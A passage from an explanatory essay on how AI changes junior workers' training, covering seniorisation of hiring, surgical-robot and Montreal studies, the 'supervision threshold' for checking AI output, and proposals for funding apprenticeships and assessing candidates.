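The work of juniors who do get hired may have changed. Rost and Stephany cite a study which found that, after ChatGPT's release, software vacancies for juniors fell relative to those for seniors, and employers asked for more experience, problem-solving and communication in the junior vacancies that remained. Rost and Stephany call this "seniorisation". In a law office, it might mean that a junior checks contracts drafted by AI instead of drafting them.

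Matt Beane, who studies how people learn at work, found that an earlier technology, the surgical robot, reduced trainees' hands-on practice. For *Shadow Learning* (2019), he observed surgical training at five sites over two years and interviewed people at 13 leading American teaching hospitals. In traditional open surgery, the surgeon needs another pair of hands, so trainees gradually do more of the operation. With a robot, the surgeon can control the instruments from a console with much less help, and the trainees mostly watched.

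Only a minority of trainees became competent with the robot, largely by bending the rules. They specialised early at the expense of their general training, rehearsed on their own, and operated with less supervision than hospital policy required. The robot could not operate by itself, but making the expert less dependent on the trainee was enough to disrupt training. AI can also make a senior lawyer or programmer less dependent on trainees. Beane argues in *Why the Expert-Novice Bond Matters in the Age of Intelligent Technology* that it isn't too late to preserve learning by apprenticeship.

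*Does AI help young workers learn—or just work faster?* (LaSalle, 2026) describes a small Montreal study in which 26 young professionals aged 22 to 35, most with less than five years' experience, logged their AI use for a week and then gave interviews. They mainly used AI to write, summarise, translate and look things up, and even the heaviest users generally gave it only a limited part of their work.

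Some juniors used AI as a tutor. One learned enough to work on an infrastructure project despite little experience in that field. Another asked AI questions to avoid pestering colleagues, which would save the employer some supervision but could also deprive the junior of a useful conversation. Some did tasks without AI to build the skill, though it took longer. Juniors who saved time often spent it on other tasks or faced higher expectations from their employer.

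The Montreal researchers think people who question AI's answers and try to understand its explanations benefit most. They did not test anyone's skill, so they can't tell whether these people learned more or just felt that they did. Nearly two-thirds of the participants had a master's degree, and school-leavers in a first job might be less able to decide which tasks they need to practise.

### Who will be able to check the work?

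A person who has drafted 50 contracts knows which clauses tend to cause trouble. Someone who has only read AI drafts may see that a clause is present without noticing that it doesn't protect the client. Checking an AI draft therefore requires knowledge that people used to gain by drafting. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, makes a similar argument about researchers, doctors and judges, whose judgement grew out of "productive struggle" with routine work early in their careers.

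Garicano calls the level of skill a person needs to supervise AI the "supervision threshold". People above it can use AI to do far more than before, while people below it compete with AI and can't reliably correct it. The threshold rises as models improve, so a junior who needs five years to reach today's threshold may find that it has risen by then.

A shortage of people above the threshold would take years to appear. Suppose a firm has 40 reliable checkers, two retire each year, and half of the juniors it hires become reliable checkers after ten years. It needs to hire four juniors a year to keep 40 checkers. If it hires only two a year from now on, it will still have 40 checkers for ten years, because juniors hired earlier will keep finishing their training. After that, it will gain one checker a year and lose two, so ten years later it will have 30.

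A firm that saves money by not training beginners will later have fewer experienced staff to check AI's work. If AI can do the checking by then, the firm was right to save the money. If not, it will have to hire from rivals, which may also have stopped training beginners. Employment data from 2022 to 2026 can't show which will happen.

Juniors might also learn to check work through exercises in which an employer plants errors in AI drafts, asks them to find the errors, and explains the ones they missed. A month of this could give them more practice at finding errors than a year of ordinary drafting. The patent-lawyer trial can't show whether this would work, because it had few juniors and didn't train them to find errors.

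### The case for shorter and broader training

Juniors never learned much from some of their routine work. A junior who has formatted 20 slide decks probably learns little from the next 200, and AI could free that time for meeting clients or working on harder problems. In Garicano and Rayo's model, this is the case where AI raises the level experts can reach faster than the level at which juniors start, so juniors start higher and still have much to learn.

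The strongest evidence for faster training comes from customer support, where new agents with the assistant got up to speed months sooner than those without it. The German IT apprentices with ChatGPT also got much further with tasks beyond their curriculum. In the earlier calculation, such a junior might well bring in the missing 30,000 by doing new work.

This evidence covers how much juniors produce with AI, but supervisors need to know more than that. Training may get shorter because juniors learn the same things faster, or because the employer has less reason to keep teaching them, as in Garicano and Rayo's model when the ratio falls below e. A firm that cut its training from five years to two could call the change progress in either case.

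Brynjolfsson and colleagues find flat or rising employment in occupations where AI complements workers, but the growth is mainly among experienced people. If AI were already widening opportunities for juniors, one might expect employers in these occupations to hire more of them.

### What institutions can do

Governments can pay for part of the training. According to Silicon Continent, Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training in judgement. In the earlier example, a refund of two-thirds of the wage would cover the 30,000 shortfall. The article cites no evaluation of the scheme, and it would be hard to tell how much of the money went to firms that would have trained people anyway.

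Competing firms could also share the cost of training, so it would matter less if a trainee moved from one to another. Garicano suggests this but gives no results. Kellogg Insight mentions contracts under which trainees would accept lower pay for a long period after training. These would address the financing problem directly, but they would cost trainees a lot and might tie them to a bad employer.

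Universities could teach more before people start work, so that graduates begin above the level of AI alone. Rayo favours teaching principles that apply to many kinds of work, because they help people direct AI and judge its output. That is plausible, but a course can't easily replace years of watching an expert deal with real clients, and the level graduates must reach keeps rising.

The simplest evidence-backed step firms can take is to seat juniors near experienced colleagues. Emanuel and colleagues studied how this affected engineers, using office closures and later return-to-office rules. That is better evidence than a survey, but the study was not about AI. The Montreal researchers recommend clear rules on AI and managers who take time to discuss it. Seventeen of their 26 participants worked somewhere with an AI policy or guardrails, too few to establish whether such rules improve learning.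 Trials of training designs, such as tutors that withhold the answer, provide firmer evidence, but they mostly involve students and short tasks.

Employers also need new ways to assess juniors, because finished work is now weaker evidence of the ability of the person who handed it in. In *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes a group of theory faculty's advice to academic hiring committees. The group wants committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. The STOC conference, with a similar aim, requires authors to explain their papers on video.

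No trial seems to have tested whether committees that follow this advice choose better researchers. But the experiment in which students built games with a coding agent supports the reasoning behind it. Nearly all the games were good, even though the students differed widely in how well they understood their code.

Interviews that test understanding take up experts' time and may favour confident speakers. Candidates could also prepare by having a model explain their paper until they can repeat the explanation. Interviewers could make that harder by asking unexpected questions, such as what happens to the proof if one assumption fails. A candidate who can answer those has probably learned the material, even if a model taught it to them.
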